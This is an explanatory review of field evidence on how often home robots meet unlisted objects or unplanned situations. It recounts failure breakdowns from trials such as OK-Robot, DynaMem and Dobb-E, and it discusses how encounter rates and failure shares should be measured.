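# How often home robots meet objects and situations they were not built to recognize: the field evidence

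## What counts as an unknown object, and how its frequency could be measured

A home robot is a mobile machine that does chores or errands in a private dwelling, such as vacuuming a floor or carrying a cup to the sink. Before it can act on an object, its software usually has to match the camera images to a category or phrase that a person chose beforehand. Homes contain more kinds of things than anyone has listed. How often a robot meets an object that no chosen category or phrase covers, and how many of its failures result, can be measured, but the answers depend heavily on what one counts.

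In *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) brought a wheeled robot with one arm into ten New York homes that were new to it and sent it to fetch things that happened to be lying around. In the tenth home, one of these was a wooden workout gripper, presumably the sprung hand exerciser that people squeeze to strengthen their grip. The robot never tried to pick it up because its map of the room did not return the gripper's location, and the researchers recorded a navigation failure.

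Was the gripper an unknown object? That depends on which list one checks.

### The lists an object can be missing from

The detector, the software that finds and names objects in camera images, works from a list of labels. Liu and colleagues derived OK-Robot's list of about 200 everyday names from ScanNet200, a dataset of labelled indoor scans. The list includes "dumbbell" and "fish oil" but has no entry for a gripper or hand exerciser. It also includes "object", which, taken literally, covers everything in any home.

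The training data provide another list, the kinds of object in the examples from which the robot learned its skills. Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023) made this list explicit in *HomeRobot*, a benchmark for fetching and placing household objects. They sorted 2,535 simulated objects into 129 categories and held 44 of the categories back from training. In their tests with a physical robot, cups and bowls came from the training categories, while lemons and Rubik's cubes did not. Every individual object was new to the robot, including the cups, but an object counts as out-of-vocabulary only if its category is new.

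Safety rules can also name specific objects. A designer might write that the arm must never carry a full cup over a laptop. The planner that Liu and colleagues describe has no such rule. It marks every occupied spot on the map as an obstacle and keeps 20 cm away from it, so an unlisted vase gets as much clearance as a listed chair, but scissors get no more than a sponge.

"Out-of-vocabulary" means little unless we specify which list the object is missing from. The lemon in the HomeRobot tests was absent from the training data for the learned skills, but it was among the detector's labels because the system gave the detector the name of whatever it had to fetch. Scissors are on OK-Robot's label list but not in any navigation rule.

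### Closed-set and open-vocabulary detectors

A closed-set detector can only return labels from a fixed list. It picks out regions of the image that may hold an object, scores each region against every category on the list, and reports the best-scoring category. Adding a category means retraining the model, as *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) points out. If an object's category is not on the list, the detector either misses the object or assigns it to the wrong category.

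*NEST* (2026) measures this on a standard benchmark whose test images contain 15,704 objects of kinds absent from the detector's classes. Without an "unknown" output, the detector found 67.3% of those objects but labeled every one it found as a familiar class. When only that output was added, the detector correctly labeled just 0.52% of the objects as unknown. It scored empty background as even less familiar than the unknown objects, so background displaced them from the 100 detections kept for each image.

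An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever a text phrase names. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, lay out the usual procedure. A text encoder turns each phrase $q_i$ into a vector $e_i^q$. An image encoder turns a region of the picture into a vector $e^I$ in the same space. The software then measures how similar the region is to each phrase and picks the closest:

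$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_i \; \mathrm{sim}(e^I, e_i^q)$$

Adding a phrase requires no retraining, but someone still has to supply the phrases, and the procedure above can only choose among the ones it has. *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (2022), which introduced the detector that OK-Robot uses, treats closed-set detection as the special case in which every image gets the same complete list of phrases. A robot that scans a room before anyone has asked for anything is close to that special case. Even a detector that needs no prompt may use a built-in list. The "prompt-free" mode of YOLOE, a popular model, matches objects against 4,585 built-in tags, according to *Identifying the Unknown* (2026).

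Miller and colleagues tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on ordinary photographs after removing from the phrase list the name of everything labelled in the picture, so that any detection had to be wrong. The detectors produced between 20 and 300 wrong detections per photograph on average. Many had low confidence scores, but with a threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct detections from the ordinary test, at best about one in five of the remaining detections was correct. The researchers also tried a longer phrase list on image classifiers, which name a whole picture and work by the same matching. Both accuracy and the ability to reject unknown things fell.

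Those detectors are now several years old. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, describes a model trained with 4 million distinct concept labels and a separate component that judges whether the named object is present. It reports double the accuracy of earlier systems. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026), a language model working from stored captions correctly rejected only 9% of searches for absent objects. A visual check with SAM 3 raised that to 68%. Narrowing the candidates first with a retrieval step raised it to 78%, which means the robot still wrongly reported finding the object in roughly one in five of these searches.

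Even when people can use any phrase to describe an object, there may also not be one that works well. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), 16 people wrote prompts for 507 instances of novel objects, with five attempts each. The two detectors tested each located the object in only about 23% of cases.

The workout gripper is therefore harder to classify than it first looks. OK-Robot uses its 200 labels to decide which parts of the scan to box and store. It stores each boxed part as a vector and goes to the spot whose vector best matches the request. An object without its own label can still enter the map under "object" or a related word, and the robot can then find it. That is probably how it delivered a game controller, which is not on the list either, in the same home. It failed to locate a brown box, although "box" is on the list. Both the box and the gripper are retrieval failures, because the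 map did not return the requested object. A missing label may have contributed to the gripper failure.

An unanticipated situation is an arrangement or activity that the designers did not plan for, even if every object in it is familiar. OK-Robot's map stays fixed after the first scan, so if someone then pulls a chair into a passage, the map still shows free floor there, even though "chair" is on the label list.

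### Four quantities with four denominators

People who ask how often a robot meets something unknown may have any of the following in mind.

| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter rate | Out-of-vocabulary objects or unanticipated situations the robot meets | Tasks, hours or days of operation |
| Recognition error rate | Objects the detector misses or misnames | Objects in its view (all of them, or only the unknown ones) |
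| Failure share | Failed trials that trace to an unrecognized object or situation | All failed trials |
| Harm rate | Events that injure someone or damage something | Tasks, hours or days of operation |

The four measures can differ widely, and none can be calculated from the other three. In an invented example, a robot runs 100 errands and passes 400 objects that its detector has no label for. The detector misnames 280 and correctly marks the other 120 as unfamiliar. Thirty errands fail, six of them because of an unrecognized object, and on one errand the robot breaks a vase. The encounter rate is then 4 per errand, the recognition error rate on unknown objects is 70%, the failure share is 20%, and the harm rate is 1 per 100 errands.

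A robot that fails more often can still do less harm. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared several control programs on a task in which two robot arms flip and serve a pancake. One program finished the task in 4 of 23 runs but never hit anything. Another finished 11 of 17 and collided with something in 2 of them.

Most published robot trials provide evidence about the failure share, and some about recognition errors. They provide much less about the encounter rate, because they score only the object the robot was sent for. In HomeRobot, all four scored stages concern the requested object and the furniture it moves between. In OK-Robot, the experimenters chose 10 to 20 objects per room that would fit in the gripper, and the results table has one row per chosen object. Neither records the other things in the room, such as a cable on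 the floor or an aquarium in the corner. If the robot mistakes one of these for something else but still delivers the requested cup, the trial counts as a success. Scoring can also leave out collisions. In an example report that Kress-Gazit and colleagues include, the task is to put an energy bar on a tray, and they state that they did not count collisions with other items as failures.

Measuring the encounter rate would take a different kind of study. Researchers would have to record what the robot's cameras pick up over ordinary days, have people name every object that comes near it, check those names against a stated list, and divide the number of encounters with unlisted objects by the hours recorded. They would still face awkward choices, such as whether an unlisted lamp that the robot passes forty times a day is one encounter or forty. Counting every pass is right for a designer worried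 about collisions, but counting the lamp once makes more sense for estimating the chance that the next object is of a kind never seen before, which statisticians call the missing mass. No published trial in lived-in homes appears to have measured the encounter rate this way.

### Why a failure share depends on who assigns the causes

Liu and colleagues checked whether the map could locate each object, then ran the pick-up and delivery only on the objects it could locate. Each failed trial therefore carries one label, the stage at which it stopped. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it hides any problems that would have occurred at later stages. The workout gripper might also have slipped out of the robot's fingers, but that was never tested. "Navigation failure" also covers several possible causes: the missing label, a poor view in the phone scan, or odd wording in the request, which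 an AI model had written from a picture. In one case the robot could not find a "grey eye glass box" but did find a "grey eyeglass box", a failure that could be classed as either an unrecognized object or a spelling problem. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this sensitivity to wording by varying only the phrase while keeping the picture and the meaning fixed.

Suppose ten errands fail. In two, the robot never locates the object. In three others, it reaches the right spot but mistakes the object for something else and so grips it badly. Recognition accounts for 20% of the failures if each is classified by the stage where the errand stopped, but 50% if every failure to which misrecognition contributed is counted. A third measure is whether the errand would have succeeded with perfect recognition. Designers probably care about this most, but measuring it requires running the trial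 again with the recognition corrected.

Even the denominator can be disputed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three members of their team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success.

### How much a handful of trials can show

Trials in real homes are slow and expensive, so the counts are small. A 95% interval is a way of showing how much a small count leaves open: it is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the same experiment, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The textbook version fails on small samples. For 1 success in 3 trials it runs from −20% to 87%, and for 0 in 3 it shrinks to a single point. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which behaves well with as few as three runs.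 For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 1/3$ and $n = 3$, this gives 0.43 ± 0.37, or about 6% to 79%, so a robot that succeeds once in three tries could be nearly useless or fairly good.

The same arithmetic applies to a failure share, but the uncertainty is greater because the denominator includes only the trials that failed. If a study traces one of its three failures to an unrecognized object, its failure share is also between 6% and 79%. A count of zero is weak evidence too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 356 trials of each system, and few robot studies run nearly that many.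 *VoLo* (2026), a study of a robot that carries out long manipulation tasks, ran 42 trials per system and declined to rank three variants of its design because their intervals overlapped heavily.

These formulas also assume that trials are independent, but trials in one home are not. Ten objects in the same kitchen share the lighting, the clutter and the scan. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding program, which succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganized the laboratory, it succeeded in 0 of 8 runs with the same starting arrangements of the shirt. The Wilson intervals, 43% to 82% before and 0% to 32% after, do not overlap. Twenty more runs on the earlier setup would have narrowed its interval but would not have predicted the drop. For home robots, the number of homes in a study is therefore probably at least as important as the number of trials.

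## Pick-and-place trials in lived-in homes

Liu and colleagues tested OK-Robot in ten homes and published the results at the start of 2024. Their trials appear to be the best-documented case of a robot fetching ordinary objects where people live. The robot's models are now several generations old, so its success rates are out of date. The trials are still useful because the researchers published the outcome of every errand, object by object, along with the detector's complete label list. Anyone can use these to check how often the robot failed on objects that are not on the list.

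### How OK-Robot fetches an object

Someone first walks through the room with an iPhone, using an app that records depth and the phone's position along with the video. This takes less than a minute. Software runs the detector on each frame, cuts out whatever matches one of the 200 labels, and turns each cut-out into a vector with CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same space. The map is a grid of 5 cm cubes. Each occupied cube $v$ carries a vector $f_v$, an average over the cut-outs that cover it, weighted by the detector's confidence. When someone asks for an object, CLIP turns the phrase into a vector $e_q$, and the robot heads for the cube with the best match:

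$$v^* = \arg\max_v \; f_v \cdot e_q$$

OK-Robot's map always returns the location of the highest-scoring cube, even if the detector missed the object or the object is in another room. The robot can therefore go to the wrong thing, and it has no way to report that it found nothing.

A request can identify an object by a nearby landmark, as in a moisturizer on a white rack. The software takes the 10 best matches for the moisturizer and the 50 best for the rack, then chooses the moisturizer match closest to any of the rack matches.

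The robot parks within arm's reach of the target, leaving room for the gripper to move. Its head camera takes a picture with depth, and a pretrained model called AnyGrasp proposes ways to grip everything in view. A second recognition step uses the wording of the request, not the label list, to outline the requested object, and discards every grip outside the outline. The software gives priority to horizontal grips because they tolerate small calibration errors. To put the object down, the robot looks up the destination in the same map, drives there and opens the gripper about 20 cm above the surface. The system doesn't check whether each step has worked, so one mistake usually ends the errand.

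Friends and colleagues of the researchers hosted the trials. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, wrote the request for each object, so the experimenters could not choose phrases they knew would work.

### As found, and after tidying

In rooms left as they were, OK-Robot completed 58.5% of its pick-and-place tasks. The winning entry in the 2023 HomeRobot challenge had completed 33%. OK-Robot's success rate rose to 82.4% after the researchers tidied each room twice and repeated the tasks with fewer objects. They kept objects that were easy to tell apart, cleared the clutter around them and generally moved them to places the arm could reach. They also improved the wording of some tasks and removed objects that were too large, too translucent or too slippery.

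Retrieval failures fell from 15% of trials to 12% and then 4% over the three rounds, and manipulation failures from 25% to 16% and then 13%. Because the researchers changed the objects, their positions and the wording together, we cannot determine from these figures how much each change helped.

In Liu and colleagues' finer breakdown, which pools all three rounds, the most common causes of failure were retrieving the wrong object from the map (9.3% of trials), a difficult pose from the grasping model (8.0%) and hardware trouble (7.5%). These percentages understate the problems of an untidied home because more than half of the pooled trials took place after tidying.

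### Recounting the first-pass trials

For a robot arriving in an ordinary home, the first-pass trials matter most. The published table lists 171 of them. Counting its rows gives 101 successes, 26 retrieval failures, 42 manipulation failures and 2 placing failures. (The reported 58.5% implies 100 successes, so one row differs.)

The robot located 145 of the 171 objects (85%), picked up 103 of those (71%) and put down 101 of those (98%). In 26 of the 70 failures, the robot did not locate the object (37%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 49%).

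This is roughly an upper limit on the share of failures that unrecognized objects caused, because many of the 26 lost objects were familiar things that the robot confused with something else, as the next counts show. The true share could be higher, since the robot can also misidentify an object when outlining it before a grasp, and that error would appear in the table as a manipulation failure.

By a rough estimate from these counts, success would have risen from 59% to about 70% if the map had located every object and the 26 lost ones had been as easy to handle as the rest. Perfect grasping, with those 26 still lost, would have raised it to about 83%. OK-Robot can recognize a book or a chocolate bar, but its two-fingered gripper struggles to lift flat things off a surface. It also could not lift a full bottle of dish soap, because the extended arm carries at most 1 kg.

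Results varied widely between homes. The robot completed 14 of 17 errands in Home 8, where it lost nothing, and 5 of 17 in Home 9. It lost four objects in Home 6, the most in any home. With this much variation between ten homes, the interval above is probably too narrow.

### How much the label list explains

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the robot missed objects because its detector had no name for them. The comparison below of the 171 requests with the 200 labels is a new hand count, not a result from their paper.

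Under the coding rule, an object counts as labelled if a noun for it or its container appears both in the request and on the list. Words for colour, material or purpose do not count, so "shoe" does not cover a shoe brush. Singular and plural forms count as the same word, and "pack", "packet" and "packaging" count as "package". A broad label counts only if the request uses the same word, so "toy" covers a toy monkey but "clothes" does not cover socks.

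| Detector's label list | Objects requested | Not located | Share not located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a matching label | 119 | 17 | 14% |
| Has no matching label | 52 | 9 | 17% |
| All first-pass trials | 171 | 26 | 15% |

The nine lost objects without a label were a jar of hair cream, a moisturizer, a plastic cover, a scrubber, a pencil sharpener, a pair of socks, a tube or tin of tiger balm, a shoe brush and the workout gripper. The robot located the other 43 of the 52 unlabeled objects it was sent for. Unlabeled objects made up about a third of the retrieval failures and about a third of everything the robot was sent for, so missing labels do not seem to have made failure more likely.

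In Homes 6 and 8, the robot located every object that had no label. Home 8 had eight such objects out of 17: gloves, peanut butter, Nutella, red pepper sauce, steel wool, pretzels, crisps and a playing card. Home 6 had only two, a wrapped chocolate and a tea carton. The four objects the robot failed to locate in Home 6 all match a label: a box of burn ointment, a vitamin bottle, a bottle of milk tea and some hand wash.

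The robot lost nine objects that had no label. It would have lost seven or eight if it had lost them at the same rate as labeled objects, so missing labels caused an estimated one or two of the 70 first-pass failures, or about 2%. There are too few data to be confident in such a low estimate. The data are also compatible with a gap of 15 percentage points between the loss rates for labeled and unlabeled objects, in which case missing labels would account for about eight of the 70 failures.

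The coding rule is somewhat arbitrary. A "fanta can" counts as labelled because of the word "can", while a "pepsi" does not, although both were probably drinks cans. A stricter rule, which ignores packaging words unless the request names only the package, leaves 82 objects without a label. The robot lost 13 of those (16%) and 13 of the other 89 (15%), so the conclusion is the same under either rule.

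A missing label probably matters so little because the detector can still box a jar of peanut butter as a "container", and CLIP then compares the picture directly with the words "blue peanut butter". That is probably also why the robot could deliver the unlisted game controller. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, which surely includes peanut butter. The label list does not record whether an object was rare in that collection. A wooden workout gripper may well have been rare there, in which case the obstacle would have been the training data, not the list.

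The tidier rounds support the same conclusion. In the last round, 21 of the 88 requested objects (nearly a quarter) still had no label, compared with three in ten on the first pass. The robot located 20 of those 21, and retrieval failures had become rare.

The robot also found some objects in one round but not in another, even though the label list had not changed. Of the 26 objects it failed to locate on the first pass, at least eight were requested again in a tidier round, and it eventually located all eight. One was the shoe brush, which the robot located on the second attempt but could not pick up, with the same request and still no label on the list. The second round also had at least 13 retrieval failures on objects that the robot had located on the first pass, including black pepper, a hand sanitizer and a power adapter. "Pepper", "hand sanitizer" and "adapter" are all on the list.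 Whether the robot finds an object seems to depend heavily on the particular scan and on what is nearby.

This comparison also gives an approximate encounter rate for the requested objects. In ordinary New York homes, about three in ten of these objects, all of which would fit in the gripper, had no match on a list of 200 household labels, or nearly half under the stricter rule. The share ranged from 2 of 17 in Home 6 to 9 of 17 in Home 4. A robot on an errand also passes many things that nobody asked for, so it must meet more unlisted objects per errand than these figures indicate.

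### Wording and look-alikes

The paper shows six objects that the map failed to return under one phrase but returned under another. For example, the robot failed to find a can when asked for an "orange soda can" but found it when asked for a "metallic golden beverage can". Similarly, "brown bandage roll" failed but "brown medical bandage" worked. "McDonalds french fries container" had to be changed to "fast-food french fries container", and "red insecticide" to "red spray on brown shelf". In several pairs, both phrases contain the same noun from the label list, such as "can" or "container", so the list cannot explain why only one phrase worked.

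All six successful phrases appear in the table of first-pass trials. The paper does not state whether the researchers tried the failing phrases first. If they did, retrieval failed 32 times on the robot's first attempts, rather than 26, and accounted for 43% of all failures. People who live with a robot will not have an experimenter to reword their requests.

A phrase that works once may fail later. OK-Robot found the "metallic golden beverage can" on the first pass, failed to find it after the first tidying, and found it again after the second.

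Liu and colleagues trace most of these failures to rooms with several objects that look alike or have similar meanings. In Home 2, the lost moisturizer was blue, as were four other objects on that room's list: a bottle, a bottle of hair oil, a tube of hair gel and a pack of pretzels. A robot can go to the hair oil by mistake even if it recognizes bottles. The researchers suggest that the robot should show the user what it has retrieved and ask for confirmation, which would help with both unlisted objects and look-alikes.

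### When every requested category is familiar

Two earlier studies tested robots only on kinds of object that their detectors were built to recognize. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) sent a robot through six unfamiliar homes to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. The robot started without a map and only had to stop within a metre of the right kind of object. The best of three navigation methods, using the closed-set detector Mask R-CNN, succeeded in 90% of 60 trials.

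None of the robot's six failures was a recognition error. In one, the robot did not explore well enough. The other five involved the depth sensor, which sometimes made an open door look closed on the map when the robot approached at an angle. Reflections from mirrors and television screens also caused sensor errors. A television was one of the six things the robot was looking for, so these are examples of unanticipated situations involving familiar objects.

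With only six failures, the data are still compatible with recognition errors causing up to 39% of failures. The restriction to six categories matters more, because the study cannot record a failure to find an unlisted object if nobody asks the robot for one. Simulation was also misleading about the causes of failure. Gervet and colleagues found that misrecognition caused more than half of the same method's failures on a simulated benchmark, partly because imperfect 3D scans made ordinary objects hard to recognize.

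Chang, Gervet and colleagues (2023), in *GOAT*, tested a system on more varied requests. A four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot searched nine rented homes for 675 goals, covering more than 200 individual objects in 15 categories. Each request was a category ("cup"), a photograph of a particular object, or a description such as "the potted plant next to the couch". The robot reached 94% of the category goals, 86% of the photographed objects and 68% of the described ones.

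The detector and the 15 categories were the same throughout, so the drop from 94% to 68% mostly reflects difficulty telling which plant or chair the person meant. A simplified version of the system, which walked to the nearest object of the right category and ignored any further detail, still reached 94% of the category goals but only 28% of the described objects. In a home with two similar mugs, a robot may choose the wrong one more often than it fails to recognize a mug.

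The full system also did better as it saw more of the home. It reached 60% of the first goals in each run and 90% from the fifth goal onwards, although its vocabulary had not grown. In a smaller test with 30 fetch-and-carry requests in three homes, the robot found 79% of the objects and 87% of the places to put them.

GOAT also used Mask R-CNN, although open-vocabulary detectors were available by then. Chang and colleagues found the newer models significantly worse in their test homes, especially on common categories. They suspected that accepting any phrase makes these models less robust. Open-vocabulary detectors have improved a great deal since that 2023 comparison, but replacing a short list of categories with an open vocabulary may still improve coverage of rare objects while reducing accuracy on common ones, which a robot meets much more often.

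### Objects that move

OK-Robot's map is fixed, so it also fails when people move things around. *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that updates its map as the robot drives. If the camera can see straight through a place where the map has an object, the software deletes the object. Before the robot sets off, a detector checks the most recent picture of the object's likely location, and the system can report that the object is not there.

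The researchers compared the two systems in a kitchen, a game room and a meeting room at their laboratory, moving objects between rounds. OK-Robot completed 30% of 30 errands and DynaMem 70%. OK-Robot failed 16 of the 30 because it could not find an object that had moved, while DynaMem had this problem in two. OK-Robot could presumably find the same kinds of object when they stayed still, so over half of its errands failed because its designers had not provided for objects being moved, rather than because it met an unknown object.

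DynaMem ran 17 errands in two New York apartments and completed nine. Of the eight failures, four happened during navigation, three during grasping and one while putting the object down. In two of the navigation failures, the robot did not find the object or mistook something else for it. In the other two, it stopped in a poor position for the arm. In the laboratory, one of the system's two search methods tended to return a blue bowl when asked for a red one.

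Some of the difficulty comes from the requests themselves. DynaMem gave five people recorded scans and search phrases and asked them to locate each object or say it was absent. They were right 82% of the time, while the best automatic method reached 75% on the same benchmark. Better recognition is unlikely to eliminate errors on phrases that people also find hard to match to an object.

*DynaMem* has since served as a baseline for newer systems. In *Dynamic Resilient Spatio-Semantic Memory with Hybrid Localization for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), it completed 39 of 80 errands in four real-world scenes where the researchers moved the target by hand during the run. Based on the attempts reported for each stage, 30 of the 41 failures happened during navigation, 6 during pickup and 5 during placing. The paper's own system, which keeps searching when its target is gone, completed 50 of 80.

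In OK-Robot's first-pass trials, where nobody moved anything, 60% of failures were manipulation failures, whereas 73% here were navigation failures. The robots and rooms differ, but moving the targets probably explains much of the difference. A study's protocol can therefore determine whether search or grasping looks like the main problem, even without unknown objects.

### Failure shares in newer trials

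Two other recent systems have failure breakdowns from physical trials, though these should not be taken as results from lived-in homes. *BINDER* (2025) describes a robot that updates its model of the scene while it drives. In 120 trials, the robot failed 18 times before or during the grasp. In two of these failures it went to the wrong place or did not find the target there, and in three it reached the right area but did not detect the object. In four others, a person stopped the robot just before a possible collision.

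*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested a robot that can ask its user questions. The robot completed 78.3% of 60 episodes, and only two of the 13 failures came from misunderstanding what it saw. Some of its individual movements were less dependable. For example, it succeeded in all 120 attempts to close things but only 63% of attempts to open them.

The table lists these counts beside those from homes. It includes every failure in which the robot did not find the target or mistook something else for it, whether or not the kind of object was unfamiliar.

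| Trials | Setting | Target not found or misidentified | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, OK-Robot first pass | Ten homes | 26 of 70 failures (37%) | 27–49% |
| Gervet and colleagues, best method | Six homes, six known categories | 0 of 6 failures | 0–39% |
| Liu and colleagues, DynaMem | Two apartments | 2 of 8 failures (25%) | 7–59% |
| *BINDER* | Physical trials | 5 of 18 failures up to the grasp (28%) | 12–51% |
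| *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* | Physical trials | 2 of 13 failures (15%) | 4–42% |

The intervals overlap too much to show whether newer systems have a smaller share than OK-Robot. The table also doesn't show how many of the lost objects were of an unknown kind. Of the five systems, only OK-Robot has a published record detailed enough to check this, and its unlabeled objects were lost about as often as the rest.

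A robot can also complete considerably more tasks without recognizing anything new. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared a new system with an adapted version of OK-Robot. In a step-by-step breakdown, both found the target 70% of the time. The new system still completed 71.7% of its tasks, compared with 53.3% for the adapted OK-Robot, because it positioned its base better before reaching and retried after mistakes. Without its recovery routine, its success rate fell to 55%.

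## Trials of robots that learn their movements from demonstrations

OK-Robot finds an object by matching a picture to a phrase. Many newer home robots skip that step for most of their movements and use imitation learning instead. People record themselves doing a task, and a neural network learns to predict each movement from the camera images just before it. The robot then feeds its own camera images to the network and carries out the predicted movements.

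The simplest version is called behavior cloning. Given recorded observations $o_t$ (camera images, sometimes with depth) and the movements $a_t$ that people made, training adjusts the network $f_\theta$ to keep the total squared error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_t \lVert f_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Dobb-E, a system from 2023, represents each movement as seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it and one for how far it opens. It uses no object names. The robot can pull open a drawer without having a label for drawers, so there is no list of known objects to check against, and "unknown" has to mean unlike the training data, which is a matter of degree. A network of this kind also has no way to indicate that something is new to it, because it returns seven numbers for any picture, much as OK-Robot's map returns a location for any request.

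### Robots taught in the home where they work

*A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes* (Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system, a two-armed robot from Toyota Research Institute that avoided most of the problem by working only in the home where people had taught it. The team did not define object categories in advance because homes contain too many rare things. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrated each task once, and the robot stored images of the scene and the taught actions. Later it matched what it saw to those images, point by point, and shifted the actions to fit. This is closer to adjusted playback than to behavior cloning, since no network learns the movements.

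The researchers ran three tasks ten times in each of two homes. The robot fetched a bottle from the refrigerator, took a cup out of the dishwasher, and put away objects that a person named aloud. It completed 51 of the 60 runs (85%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 92%). A run involved 45 actions on average, so completing 85% of runs required each action to work about 99.6% of the time.

All nine failures had one of two causes. Either the robot misjudged the position of an object or handle and its gripper slipped off, or it matched the scene to the wrong stored image, for example by mistaking a partly open cabinet for a closed one. The second is a recognition error, but the cabinet was familiar and someone had taught the robot all three states of its door. The robot did not have to handle any untaught objects in these runs, and Bajracharya and colleagues state that the system does not generalize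 beyond what people taught it. It coped with new magnets on the refrigerator and a bottle on a different shelf, but failed consistently when the researchers rotated an object by a large angle.

Dobb-E, the system presented in *On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023), extended local teaching to many more tasks. Volunteers recorded 13 hours of household actions in 22 New York homes, using a cheap reacher-grabber with an iPhone attached. The researchers used these recordings to train the part of the network that processes images, then took a one-armed wheeled robot to ten other homes. For each new task, they spent around five minutes recording about 24 demonstrations in the home and trained the network further on them. They then placed the robot facing the object and ran ten trials from slightly different starting positions.

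The robot attempted 109 tasks over about 30 days and succeeded in 81% of the trials. It succeeded in at least half of the trials on 102 tasks, though the published table gives 103. The tasks were short actions, such as closing a drawer or pulling a book off a shelf, that take a person about four seconds. The demonstrations used the same object in the same room as the trials, so the trials lacked most of the novelty that a robot would meet in a stranger's home.

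### Dobb-E's four kinds of failure

Shafiullah and colleagues sort the failures into four groups, one of which is lighting. In Home 1, the robot failed to open an air fryer when its arm cast a strong shadow across the fryer. The shadow had not been there during the demonstrations, and the failures stopped after the researchers turned on an overhead light. The results table gives 10 out of 10 for this task, presumably from the runs with the light on. But in Home 6, the robot pulled a table successfully despite strong shadows.

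Sensor limits caused some of the worst scores. In Home 3, the robot failed to open the air fryer in all 10 trials. The shiny handle interfered with the iPhone's depth sensor and also reflected whoever stood in front of it, which was a person in the demonstrations but the robot in the trials. In Home 1, the robot opened vertical blinds in only 2 of 10 trials because the depth readings through the dark window were mostly noise. A version of the network that ignored depth opened them in all 10 trials, although depth helped in most other tasks.

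The hardware also limited the robot. The arm works only up to about 1 m above the floor, which makes light switches awkward, and the robot starts to tip if it pulls hard on a heavy door near the top of its reach. The robot turned knobs in only 13 of 20 trials because the gripper had to be almost exactly centred.

The last group of failures involves memory, because Dobb-E predicts each movement from the latest image alone. In Home 3, it had to move an object from one shelf to another that looked identical, so the view just after picking the object up resembled the view just before putting it down. The robot kept moving sideways and failed all ten trials. When the researchers put a red book on the destination shelf, it succeeded in seven of ten. The table appears to list only the version with the book, so the 81% success rate includes at least two tasks that the researchers had made easier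 after seeing the robot fail.

Dobb-E tried to open air fryers in four homes. It succeeded in 29 of 30 trials across Homes 1, 8 and 10, but in none of its trials in Home 3. Any list of object labels that covered one of these air fryers would have covered all four, so an object's name explains little about whether the robot can open it.

### Why Dobb-E gives no failure share for unknown objects

The published table contains 206 failed trials out of 1,090. Shafiullah and colleagues give examples of each failure group but do not assign every failed trial to one, so we cannot calculate each group's full share. The ten failures with the shiny air fryer and the eight with the blinds came from camera or depth readings unlike those in the demonstrations. This cause therefore accounts for at least 18 of the 206 failures, or about 9%, and probably more.

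Those 18 failures all involved objects that people had demonstrated in the same room. The researchers tested no undemonstrated objects, so none of the failures could have involved one. They also left out the many tasks that they say the robot could not physically do because of its height, strength and dexterity.

The quality of the teaching also affects the results. In the laboratory, two beginners each recorded demonstrations for two tasks. The robot succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials after their first attempts at teaching, and in 70% and 90% after their second. A robot that was poorly taught to handle a familiar object can fail as badly as one that has never seen the object, and the trial result alone does not show which problem caused the failure.

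### Robots sent into new places without local lessons

Recording 24 demonstrations for every object in a home is impractical, so later systems tried to handle new objects without additional demonstrations. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network for each of five tasks: opening doors, opening drawers, standing fallen bottles and similar objects upright, picking up tissues and picking up bags. For most tasks, they collected about 1,000 demonstrations across roughly 40 environments. They then tested the robot in 25 settings absent from the training data, five for each task, with ten trials in each setting.

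Some of the 25 settings were kitchens new to the robot. For others, the researchers bought furniture online or found new bottles, bags and tissue boxes, so the trials covered fewer than 25 homes. People still placed the robot facing its target.

The robot succeeded 74.4% of the time on a single attempt. Dobb-E, which was given demonstrations on site, succeeded about 82% of the time on the four kinds of task that the two studies share. The comparison is loose because the objects differ, but it suggests that going without on-site demonstrations lowered the success rate modestly for these tasks.

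The success rate rose to 90% when the robot could detect failures and retry. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged from the robot's camera frames whether the task had worked. After a failure, the robot returned to its starting pose and tried again, up to ten times. Successful trials took 1.31 attempts on average. If the two sets of runs are comparable, retrying turned about six in ten first-attempt failures into successes. It is therefore unlikely that most of those objects were beyond the network's ability, because it succeeded on later attempts without further training. The robot scored at least 6 out of 10 in every setting.

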